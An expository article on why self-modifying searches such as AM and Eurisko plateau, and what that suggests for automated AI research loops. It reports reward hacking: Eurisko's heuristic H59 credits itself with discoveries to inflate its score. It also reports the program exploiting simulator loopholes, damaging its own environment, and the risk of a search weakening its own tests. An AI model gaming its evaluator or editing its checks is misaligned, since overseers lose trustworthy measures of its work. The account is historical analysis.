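# Why self-modifying searches plateau: the record from Eurisko, artificial life and open-ended evolution, and what it implies for automated AI research

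## How a self-modifying search works and what it means for one to plateau

A self-modifying search is a computer search that can change both its candidate solutions and its own rules for producing or judging them. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. The best known is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed from an earlier program, AM. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules of thumb. The related field of open-ended evolution studies artificial worlds in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete with no set goal. New kinds of organism are supposed to keep appearing in these worlds. Most systems in both traditions produced a burst of discoveries and then plateaued, meaning that new discoveries slowed or stopped.

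*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a fairly widespread view among AI researchers that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of attempts had all "run out of steam" at some disappointingly low level. Hall accepted that this was true of many particular programs and asked whether it had to be true of every possible one. The question now has practical importance because AI systems do a good part of the work of AI research. The older programs are the longest record of what happens when a search modifies itself.

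### The four parts of a search

These searches all work by generate-and-test. They make a candidate, test it, keep or discard it, and repeat. Each search has four parts. The representation is the language for writing candidates, and it determines what a small change to a candidate can do. The variation operators are the rules for making a new candidate from old ones, for instance by mutating one at random or recombining two. The evaluator determines which candidates the search keeps, and it can be a score, a test, a simulator, a competitor or a person. The memory holds what the search has kept, and the next round starts from it.

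In *Evolutionary Computing*, a short introduction to search methods modelled on natural selection, Eiben and Schoenauer put the evaluator's share of the computation at 99% in most real-world problems. They add that the evaluator's score is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem.

A small example is a search for a short program that sorts three numbers, held in positions A, B and C. The language has three instructions. AB compares the numbers in positions A and B and swaps them if they are out of order, and BC and AC do the same for their pairs. A program is a list of these instructions. The variation operator adds, removes or replaces one instruction at random. The evaluator runs the program on all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 and counts how many come out sorted. The memory holds only the best program so far, and a new program replaces it only if it scores higher.

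The empty program scores 1, because one of the six orderings needs no sorting. The program AB scores 2. Adding BC raises the score to 4, and adding AB again raises it to 6, the maximum. The candidate is now a working sorter, but the rules of the search have not changed. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. An agent that only improves one piece of code on one problem "ends the run as it started", and improvement becomes recursive only when the means of improving get better too.

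### Letting the search change its own parts

Suppose the sorting search could alter its variation operator. It might find that additions had raised the score more often than removals, and shift towards additions. Its hit rate, the share of new candidates that are useful, would go up. Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that began in Germany in the 1960s, do a mild version of this. Each candidate's description includes the typical size of its own mutations, which evolves along with the rest of the description.

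The representation can also limit the search. If BC is removed from the language, no program of any length can sort the ordering 132, because neither AB nor AC changes it. The ordering 231 can't be sorted either, because it can only turn into 132, so the best possible score is 4. This is a representational limit, a ceiling set by what the representation can express or can reach by small useful changes. A search that could invent new instructions might get past it. It might also combine AB and BC into a single instruction, so that one edit could do what had taken two.

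Changing the memory can help even when the language is complete. The program AB, AC scores 2, no better than AB alone, so a search that follows the rule "replace only if better" discards it. Yet adding just one instruction, BC, would give it a perfect score of 6. A search with an archive, a store of past candidates it can branch from, could return to AB, AC and add BC.

Editing the evaluator is the most powerful change a search can make to itself, and the riskiest. A fixed evaluator gives every program that sorts all six orderings the same score of 6, whether it has three instructions or thirty, so the search has no higher score to reach. A search that could edit its evaluator might add a penalty for length or start testing lists of four numbers, which would give it room to improve again. But it might also cut the test down to the single ordering 123, which an empty program passes because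 the numbers are already sorted. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, when they built a system whose evaluators improve alongside its agents. They accept a new evaluator only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and divides them mainly by the kind of evaluator used. Nearly all describe systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator. The rest describe systems that also change the criteria for improvement, with no fixed external standard.

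Self-modification comes in degrees, depending on which parts of a system are open to change. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites the code of an AI research agent. AIDE² could rewrite the agent's rules for choosing what to edit next and for organising its memory. It could not change the tests that graded each version, the rule that the highest grade wins, or the underlying language models. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

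### Three things that go by the name of plateau

A search has plateaued when the rate at which it improves, or produces new kinds of result, falls to zero or close to it and stays there. This definition covers three different situations, and much of the disagreement about the older systems comes from treating them as one.

The score may stop rising, as it does when the sorting search reaches 6.

Or the score may go on rising, but ever more slowly. The best data on this come from bacteria. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, followed populations of *E. coli* in an unchanging laboratory environment and tested two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

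- a hyperbola, *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431), which can never pass 1.7007
- a power law, *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, which has no ceiling, though each further gain takes longer than the last

Both curves flatten and look much alike for a long stretch, but between generations 40,000 and 60,000 the hyperbola predicts a further gain of 1.3% and the power law predicts 3.9%. The nine populations tested gained 5.1% on average, so they had not reached a ceiling, even though their curve had looked as if it was approaching one.

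Finally, a search can plateau in the sense that new kinds of result stop appearing, regardless of its score. This sense matters most in artificial life, where there is often no score. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution*, loosely define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing novel organisms instead of settling into a state beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs. One contributor, Alastair Channon, pointed out that a stream of improvements proves little by itself. If strings of ones and zeros evolve in a world that favours longer strings, new adaptations will arrive indefinitely, but each will only be a longer string.

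What counts as a new kind depends on how the observer describes the system. Another contributor, Wolfgang Banzhaf, distinguished novelty that fits an existing model from novelty that requires changing the model. In the sorting search, a longer list of compare-and-swap instructions fits the model, but a program with a loop would not, and the three-instruction language has no way to write one. Two careful observers can therefore disagree about how many new kinds a search has produced, which makes these counts weaker evidence than scores.

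Some invented numbers show how the three senses come apart within a single run. Suppose the score has no maximum.

| Rounds completed | Best score | Average gain per 100 rounds since the previous row | New kinds of candidate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | – | 6 |
| 200 | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| 400 | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| 800 | 80 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 1.25 | 0 |

The score rises by ten points each time the length of the run doubles, but its rate of increase has fallen to an eighth of what it was, and no new kind of candidate has appeared since round 400. The run has plateaued if that means it has stopped producing novelty, but not if it means the score has stopped rising. Someone who looks only at rounds 1,500 to 1,600 will see a rise of just under one point, and may wrongly report that the score is flat if the measurements are noisy.

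The opposite can also happen. Once the sorting search has reached a score of 6, it can keep finding sorters that work in different ways (such as BC, AB, BC) while its score stays the same.

Real runs are often too short to show whether a search has plateaued. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. It accepted none of the 14 proposals after step 85, but it had already gone 22 steps between accepted rewrites twice, so this final stretch is not evidence for or against a plateau.

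### Candidate causes

Taylor and colleagues urge researchers to keep the observable signs of open-ended evolution apart from the mechanisms that might explain them. The same discipline helps with plateaus. A flat curve is an observation, and there are at least six proposed explanations for it:

- A fixed evaluator: once all the surviving candidates get much the same mark, the search has no signal left to follow.
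- Novelty exhaustion: the search comes to produce mostly variants of what it has already found.
- Representational limits: the language for candidates cannot express anything better, or offers no path to it through small useful changes.
- Too little knowledge: the program starts with so few facts and concepts about its subject that it soon uses up what it can build from them.
- Too little scale: the population, the running time or the simulated world is too small for the later discoveries to appear.
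- Improvements too small to pay for the next ones: each gain makes the search better at finding gains, but not by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding them.

More than one of these causes can affect the same system, and they can look identical from outside, but they differ in what would restart the search. Without its BC instruction, the sorting search stays at 4 however long it runs, which is evidence against scale as the cause. It also stays there under a harder test, but moves off 4 when BC is added. Experiments like this, which change one part and leave the rest alone, are the most useful evidence about any of the older systems, but they are scarce.

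### The automated AI research loop

In an automated AI research loop, AI systems propose, run and judge experiments meant to improve AI systems, and the results feed into the next round. The loop has the same four parts as the sorting search. The candidates are training methods, pieces of code or whole agents. The variation operator is mostly a language model that edits them. The evaluator is some mixture of benchmarks, held-out tests and human judgement, and the memory is the code base and the record of past experiments.

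The more common term, "recursive self-improvement", is too loose to be very useful here. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others apply it only to growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

Parts of the loop already run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Within any one test this is ordinary search against a fixed evaluator, since the faster code does not alter the model that wrote it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*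 (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The wider loop still depends on people at the company to set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether the older plateaus carry over. If automated AI research behaves like most earlier self-modifying searches, it should speed up for a while and then level off, but progress could keep accelerating if each round makes the next one easier by enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that acceleration would sustain itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if a one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability made AI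 research at least 15% more productive. Their back-of-the-envelope figure for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, which is not far below that threshold, and they think it has been rising lately. METR, two of whose researchers worked on the paper, lists several ways an acceleration could fade and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Anthropic thinks its own exponential trends are unlikely to turn out to be S-curves, because growth has not yet slowed in any capability it can measure. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until its growth starts to slow.

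Eurisko and the artificial worlds provide evidence about automated AI research by analogy. None of them did modern AI research, had a language model to propose changes, or ran on more than a tiny fraction of today's computing power. There are also only a handful of them, and people remember the famous ones. Other analogies suggest that a search can keep improving. Hall argued that biological evolution faced the same problem as AM and should have stalled at single-celled life, but didn't, and that the scientific community shows no visible limit to what it can learn. Recent self-modifying agents are a closer comparison. Iacob and colleagues report that these also tend to improve for a while and then plateau, although their own results come from short, early runs.

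Comparing Eurisko with automated AI research is useful only to the extent that the same cause limits both. If Eurisko plateaued because it had too little knowledge, its history is weak evidence about a system trained on much of the published scientific literature. But if the cause was how it evaluated its own discoveries, a research loop guided by a fixed set of benchmarks may have much the same problem.

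## AM and Eurisko, 1976 to 1983

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's doctoral dissertation project at Stanford, completed in 1976. Lenat gave the program some elementary mathematics and had it search for interesting ideas, with no set problem to solve. It found many, then stopped finding new ones. Lenat concluded that a discovery program would have to find new rules of thumb as well as new ideas, and he spent the next six years on Eurisko, which was meant to do both.

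### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality, union and intersection, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on an interview with Lenat. Each concept was a frame, a record with named slots for things such as its definition, its examples and more general concepts. The definition was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an instance of the concept. AM made new concepts mostly by altering these programs. For instance, the test for a "set of sets" checks that an object is a set and that all its members are sets. Changing "set" to "list" throughout turns it into a test for lists of lists.

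AM used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its work. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and put them on an agenda, each with a list of reasons and a numerical rating. AM worked on the task with the highest rating. Other heuristics created concepts or rated them. As *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) explains, a concept's rating could depend on how many examples it had, or on its links to concepts that were already rated highly.

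*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), the companion to the main Eurisko paper, describes how AM reached the idea of number. AM tested random pairs of sets for equality and found that they were hardly ever equal. One of its heuristics was to define a more general version of any test that rarely succeeds. AM's program for equality picked a member of the first set, checked that it was also in the second, removed it from both and repeated. If both sets ran out together, they were equal. AM generalized the program by dropping the check, so that it removed one member from each set at a time and succeeded whenever the two sets were the same size. From "same size" AM reached number, and then arithmetic. In one run it arrived at multiplication by four different routes.

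AM found the prime numbers using a heuristic that takes an interesting function and searches for inputs that give extreme outputs. It applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors and looked for numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. It also collected some numbers with exactly three divisors (4, 9, 25 and 49) and conjectured, correctly, that all such numbers are perfect squares. Johnson adds that AM produced versions of the theorem that numbers factor uniquely into primes and of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

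After about 200 discoveries, AM's hit rate fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected the problem was the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which fitted numbers badly. AM could not write heuristics itself, so Lenat added some better ones by hand, but Johnson reports that the hit rate rose only slightly.

### Heuristics that act on heuristics

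Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same kind of frame as its other concepts. A rule such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try generalising it" could therefore apply to a mathematical function, to another rule or to itself. Lenat calls each frame a unit in *EURISKO* (1983) and says the program had no built-in distinction between rules and rules about rules.

This was much harder to get working than Lenat had expected. In his early attempts, each heuristic was two large blocks of Lisp, one for its conditions and one for its actions. The changes that had worked so well in AM nearly always produced a useless rule. Over several years he broke the blocks up into dozens of slots, each for a particular kind of condition or action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics began to appear.

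The slots were units too, so Eurisko could extend the language in which it expressed everything else. One rule proposed splitting any slot with three times as many entries as the average. When Eurisko worked on circuit design, its "parts" slot filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries per device, and the program replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. This corresponds to a search adding instructions to its own language in the sorting example.

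Lenat's companion paper gives examples of one heuristic producing another. A very general rule looked for two slots that could hold the same type of value and generated a new heuristic for trying the case where the two values are equal. Applied to a function's two inputs, it produced a heuristic for giving a function the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Applied to a function's input and output, it produced a heuristic for looking for fixed points, which are inputs that the function leaves unchanged.

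Another rule, R26, took so much computing time that Eurisko applied the rule to itself to write a version that ran only when time was plentiful. The new version did better, and Eurisko eventually retired the original.

Eurisko gave its units Worth scores from 0 to 1,000. Many units had two, one for the thing the unit described and one for the unit's usefulness to the program. In the fleet-design game described below, the energy gun started at 500 on both. Its score as a weapon dropped to 100 after many simulated battles in which armour made ships immune to it. Its score as a unit dropped to 400 because Eurisko had spent time comparing it with other weapons without benefit.

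Eurisko ran in three nested loops, each of which went through selection, execution and a post-mortem. The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for minutes to days. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, such as finding examples of prime palindromes. The inner loop chose the heuristics to apply. After each task, the post-mortem recorded how long the task had taken and how many rules had succeeded. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might make it possible. Lenat also stored this loop as a unit so that Eurisko could edit it.

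A log saved on 24 March 1981 (Lenat, 1981) shows Eurisko modifying one of its own heuristics. Eurisko first collected 200 perfect squares, 78 primes and 200 even numbers. It then turned to H1, a heuristic for specialising anything that occasionally worked well but usually didn't. H1 itself fitted that description, so Eurisko began to specialise it. A second heuristic, H5, picked slots of H1 at random to change.

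Eurisko produced six variants of H1. One was missing some words from its English description, which had no effect on what it did. Another differed only in its Worth score, which was 535 instead of 711. A third had a more substantive change, a different test for when the rule should apply. When Eurisko returned to five of the six later in the run, none had any recorded uses.

By 29 March Eurisko had two extra rules for choosing slots, one favouring slots that defined what a unit was and the other favouring slots with high Worth. Either Lenat or the program could have written them. A log of that day's run survives in SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. It also shows Eurisko deleting new units that it could not tell apart from old ones. Eurisko deleted a unit named Abbrev-1 at task 34, but task 35 was still to look for examples of Abbrev-1.

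### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in a science-fiction game, Traveller. The game's annual Trillion Credit Squadron tournament gave each player a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of warships. The rules filled well over a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 design parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, so no one could check every design. But the battles involved little tactical skill, and the better fleet usually won, so Eurisko could use a battle simulator as its evaluator.

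Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, types of damage, the rules of battle and the idea of a game. The unit for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament. Nobody on the project had ever played the game. Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. This was a sensible choice because the game's designers had calculated that about twenty giant ships was best, and most other entrants brought similar fleets.

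Eurisko altered the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle, it listed the differences between the two fleets and drafted several rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. It then checked the rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one fit, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the other, and simulated battles between them. The alterations were random at first, but as rules built up (more ships, more armour, smaller ships), they guided later alterations, so the search was improving its own variation operator.

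The final fleet had 96 ships, just short of the limit. Seventy-five were of one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In one simulated battle, a tiny lifeboat had survived round after round because nothing could hit it, so Eurisko added a ship like that to the fleet. It then designed a nearly defenceless ship solely to destroy any similar lifeboat in an opponent's fleet, but no opponent had one.

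In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's 20, leaving Eurisko ahead by 81 ships to 15. Eurisko led 70 to 11 after the second exchange and 46 to 1 after the fourth. The fleet won the six-round tournament in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981, and most opponents resigned within minutes. The last one resigned after Lenat explained that, if Eurisko were losing, the unhittable ship could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, as many times as necessary.

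The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and many of the old designs became illegal or useless. Eurisko won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and had no armour. Johnson reports that the final rules came out only about a week before the event, which Lenat said would have been too little time in 1981. It was enough in 1982 because Eurisko had kept its more general heuristics. One of them, which recommended nearly extreme designs, quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that proved important in the final. This is the best evidence that Eurisko's improvements carried over to a new problem, although Lenat never ran the 1982 search without the old heuristics to see how much they had helped.

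Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he wrote his paper. He later told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the competition if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

Eurisko's contribution to the win is hard to determine. It used 1,300 hours of computing time on fleet design, and about every 12 hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognized the importance of some of them and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

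The 60/40 split is a guess by an interested party, and there is no unattended run to compare it with. But the guess is modest, and it implies that a person did part of the evaluation in Eurisko's best-known success. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a similar judgement by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote in 1987 that such systems depended heavily on their users to interpret the output and prune bad heuristics.

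Lenat also wrote that the program had found "not fundamental rules for fleet and ship design" but anomalies and unrealistic loopholes in the game. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. In 1982 it exploited a rule about the whole fleet's agility by designing a ship that, once damaged, fired on itself and sank so it wouldn't slow the others down. Lenat wanted to win a game, so these loopholes don't count against Eurisko as a player. But while the victories show that it could exploit a simulator, they are very little evidence that it could learn how real fleets work.

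### Mathematics, circuits and simulated animals

In mathematics, Eurisko started from the same set theory as AM, with 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat later added number theory, which brought the total to about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours, the program considered another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. These 200 included 7 useful new types of slot and 11 valuable new heuristics, or about one new heuristic every 45 hours.

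One of the eleven was that, if an inverse function is going to be used even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko had drawn this from cases such as factorisation, which is slow even though its inverse, multiplication, is quick. The advice is sound but not specific to number theory. Lenat wrote that, "sadly", the program had found no powerful heuristic specific to either set theory or number theory. This was a serious disappointment, because he had built Eurisko mainly to supply what AM had needed, new heuristics suited to the fields it uncovered.

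Many of Eurisko's "new" concepts were old ones in a different form, and the program needed a special procedure to catch them. Three of the seven new slot types were there because new functions so often turned out to be trivial, either because they always gave the same answer, returned their input unchanged, or did the same thing as the function they came from. Testing a new heuristic took about ten times the effort of testing a new concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the heuristic.

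Lenat thought the results in circuit design were much better. The task was to find three-dimensional arrangements of semiconductor and metal for use in chips, a subject with few human experts at the time. Eurisko first worked with basic materials and electric fields, and quickly reinvented the standard transistor and the silicon diode. Lenat explained that it did so because both were "short sentences" in the language he had given it. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who advised on the project, thought this approach was too low-level, so they moved the program up to conduction paths.

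Heuristics about symmetry then led almost at once to a small device that computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. It became the basic building block of the project's chip designs. About one in every 500 plausible candidates was useful, and the search took about ten times as much computing time as designing the fleets.

Eurisko also produced a remarkably small memory cell by accident. It had removed some conditions from a piece of code, including the checks for the edges of the design grid, so the program treated the left and right edges as neighbours. Lenat found the bug when he investigated why the cell was so small. He noted that the design would still work if someone built it on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist.

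The clearest comparison between guided and unguided variation comes from a lesser-known experiment in which Eurisko simulated animals that competed and reproduced with mutations. Eurisko formed rules about which mutations went well together. For instance, if animals with weaker defences did better when they were also more alert to predators, later mutations would tend to change both traits at once. The animals made almost no progress with random mutation, but improved quickly with the rules. Lenat gave no figures for this in the main paper, but he did change one part of the search and observe the effect.

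### What happened when Eurisko edited itself

Eurisko also had units for about 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own functions, and it could use them to study and rewrite its own code. One of the Lisp functions, EQ, quickly checks whether two things are the same object in the computer's memory. Another, EQUAL, checks whether they have the same contents, which can take longer. Eurisko collected examples of both and correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. It then tried adding an EQ test to the start of EQUAL, and to Lenat's surprise EQUAL ran faster. The program had accidentally found a small bug in that version of Lisp, which its maintainers fixed straight away.

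Eurisko then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code, and EQ with EQUAL in others. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the changes to EQUAL made no useful difference. Most of the changes to EQ introduced bugs, because EQ returns false for two separate objects even when their contents are the same. Studying the two functions also led Eurisko to the concept of atoms, Lisp's indivisible pieces of data, and it began overwriting parts of them that it should have left alone. This damaged the environment it was running in, and Lenat found the damage hard to stop.

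Other bad edits did less harm. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic suggested generalising it. H12's preliminary test joined several conditions with AND, and Eurisko changed the AND to OR. The new version passed the test much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another forbade generalising that kind of test at all. Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed, tracked the results, and eventually kept the first and a variant of the second. Lenat had hoped for this cycle, in which a bad change to the search leads to a better rule for making changes.

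The best-known failure was H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced. Its Worth quickly climbed to 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. The team then found that whenever a conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. A log from 20 March 1981, also in SAILDART, shows that tasks carried such lists, naming the heuristics that deserved credit for them.

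Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could also have edited any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not change. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes Eurisko as an early attempt at an evaluator that extends itself, and H59 is a real example of the danger of letting a search edit its own evaluator. Lenat responded by making part of the evaluator unchangeable, as the designers of AIDE² did more than forty years later.

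On another occasion, in an experiment Lenat called "daring but ill-advised", Eurisko produced a heuristic that rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed the program to eliminate them. Fortunately, one of the first heuristics the program eliminated was this one, which was also machine-made.

Lenat had also stored the control loop as data so that Eurisko could improve it. Eurisko's edits to the loop, he wrote, "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed on the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Storing the loop as data did let Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck, but the program never improved its own basic procedure. Its useful changes were to its heuristics, its slots and the occasional line of Lisp.

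### What anyone else can check

Nearly all of this comes from Lenat. The main exception is the tournament wins, which were public. A Traveller magazine published the 1981 results with a full list of the winning fleet. Johnson's article is independent journalism, but it relies on Lenat for what happened inside the program.

For forty years nobody could check the rest of the account against the code, because Lenat did not release Eurisko's source. When people asked him about it in later decades, he said he had not kept a copy. He died in 2023. That November a programmer, White_Flame, reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that they had found both programs in the SAILDART archive after searching for file names from Lenat's dissertation. The files had been there all along, but they were password-protected until Lenat's death.

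The recovered Eurisko runs on a modern computer. *EURISKO*, published by a second programmer, seveno4, contains the source and instructions for running it on a revived version of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote it. White_Flame says getting it to run took almost no changes. The archive also contains files for the Traveller work, but according to *eurisko lives*, a 2024 post on a Traveller players' forum, the people working on the code had not yet released them.

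The recovered version may not be the one that won the tournaments. The files come from Stanford's computers, whereas Lenat ran the fleet search on Xerox machines. Working notes in SAILDART from February and March 1981 still refer to Eurisko as a "system-to-be", only four months before the first tournament, so the program was probably changing quickly. The March logs show that Eurisko did modify its own heuristics, and that many of the modifications were as trivial as deleting words from a description.

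No one appears to have published a scholarly analysis of the recovered code. The most useful experiment would be to run the program for a few hundred hours without anyone pruning its heuristics and count how many good ones it finds.

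## Why Eurisko stopped improving, according to its author and its critics

Most explanations of Eurisko's plateau began as explanations of AM's. Lenat gave figures for AM's decline, but his main paper on Eurisko has none for Eurisko's. In 1983 he was still describing Eurisko as a success. By the time he asked why programs like it don't "just keep on going", in *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989), he had moved to another project.

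Lenat does describe Eurisko running out of things to try in one part of its search. In one run, the program gave the Traveller game an agenda separate from that of other games. The Traveller agenda then got shorter, and some days later Eurisko merged it back into the general games agenda.

Lenat changed his explanation twice. In his dissertation he blamed AM's inability to find new heuristics. By 1983 he blamed AM's representation, and by 1987 he thought both AM and Eurisko had known too little about the world.

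The dissertation's explanation has the least support. When Lenat added better heuristics to AM by hand, the hit rate hardly rose. He also calculated that each of AM's discoveries drew on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. He took this to mean that a few hundred heuristics would yield a few hundred discoveries and then no more. But the two averages show only that AM had made roughly as many discoveries as it had heuristics, not that heuristics stop producing new ones.

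### Code that grew too long to edit

In Lenat's 1983 account, AM was really searching through short Lisp programs, and it found mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related. His example is the edit that turns AM's test for sets of sets into a test for lists of lists. Slightly simplified, the original code is:

`(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))`

To generalise the concept, AM could replace "Set" with "List":

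`(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))`

AM then treated the new code as the definition of a concept, without checking that it meant anything, made a record for the concept and started looking for examples. In this case the code was meaningful, and other small edits to the same line also produce meaningful definitions. Changing only the second "Set" gives sets of lists, and changing EVERY to SOME gives sets with at least one set among their members.

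Short code makes useful accidents more likely. With ten words to choose from, there are 10,000 four-word expressions and 100 million eight-word ones, so a blind search is much more likely to find a useful idea that takes four words than one that takes eight. Longer programs are also more fragile, because their parts depend on one another. Lenat compared large programs to structures in an unstable equilibrium, where a random change usually causes an error.

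AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its hit rate fell. Many heuristics had a condition or an action longer than a page of Lisp from the start, which is why Lenat's early attempts to apply heuristics to each other went badly.

Lenat's team remedied this by breaking the code up into slots. They looked for code that many heuristics shared. For instance, many heuristics printed something just before they finished, so the team moved the print commands into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint, leaving out the details the commands had in common. They repeated this until the pieces of code averaged 3 lines and edits often produced good heuristics again. Eurisko also created slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat thought the set of slots would have to keep growing, or the program would eventually thrash,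 doing a lot of work to no effect.

If this explanation is right, a search will slow down when its candidates become too large for its editing operations to handle, and it will recover when given a more compact language. The recovery after the change to slots fits this prediction. Eurisko's attempts to edit Lisp functions also fit, because they succeeded with functions that Lenat had split into slots but almost never with large undivided blocks of code.

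The slots shortened the code, but each one also came with information about what kind of code belonged in it, what the code was for and roughly how long it should take to run. Lenat had improved the representation and added knowledge at the same time, so the recovery doesn't show which mattered.

Lenat called his own argument "admittedly circular", because he had drawn his criteria for a good domain from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain. He also suggested that Eurisko might have done poorly in mathematics because great mathematicians had left few easy discoveries, or because he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. He discounted AM's discovery of arithmetic because he had given AM the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

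Lenat listed four things that might have revived AM: new editing operations, new heuristics, new slots, or a human expert to work alongside it. He thought the slots and the expert were the most promising, ahead of the new heuristics he had set out to find in 1976.

### Discoveries that the program could not build on

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, rebuilt Eurisko as a program called Cyrano. He had talked to Lenat and spent some hours using Eurisko at Xerox, and his prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported results. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), Haase agreed that small edits had to give meaningful results but thought this was only part of the explanation. He pointed out that multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting concepts and the function that lists a number's divisors was only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both eventually. He was more impressed that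 AM had defined numbers and primes and then used them to build further definitions.

Haase (1987) explained why this matters in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*. A program that only combines its starting concepts can find a limited number of things. For example, a rule that combines two concepts at a time can produce at most 10,000 results from 100 concepts. To go further, the program must combine its own results, so they have to be in a form its rules can use. Haase called this closing the cycle of discovery.

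One of AM's rules met this closure condition simply. When some but not all examples of one class also belonged to another, the rule defined the overlap as a new class, and the rule could then be applied to that class. Haase credits this rule with the discovery of primes, though his account differs slightly from Lenat's. In his version, AM found that some factorisations were pairs, defined those as a class, and checked which numbers had them. It could then restrict addition to primes, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture.

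Another rule, CANONIZE, made AM's most important discovery and broke the cycle. CANONIZE took two tests, one looser than the other, and looked for a function *f* that linked them in this way:

*x* and *y* pass the looser test exactly when *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) pass the stricter one.

AM's stricter test was whether two lists were equal, and its looser test was whether they were the same size. CANONIZE found that *f* could replace every member of a list with the symbol T. The lists (a, b, c) and (7, 2, 9) both become (T, T, T), and any two lists become equal exactly when they are the same size. Lenat named the resulting collections of Ts "Numbers", and AM went on to arithmetic.

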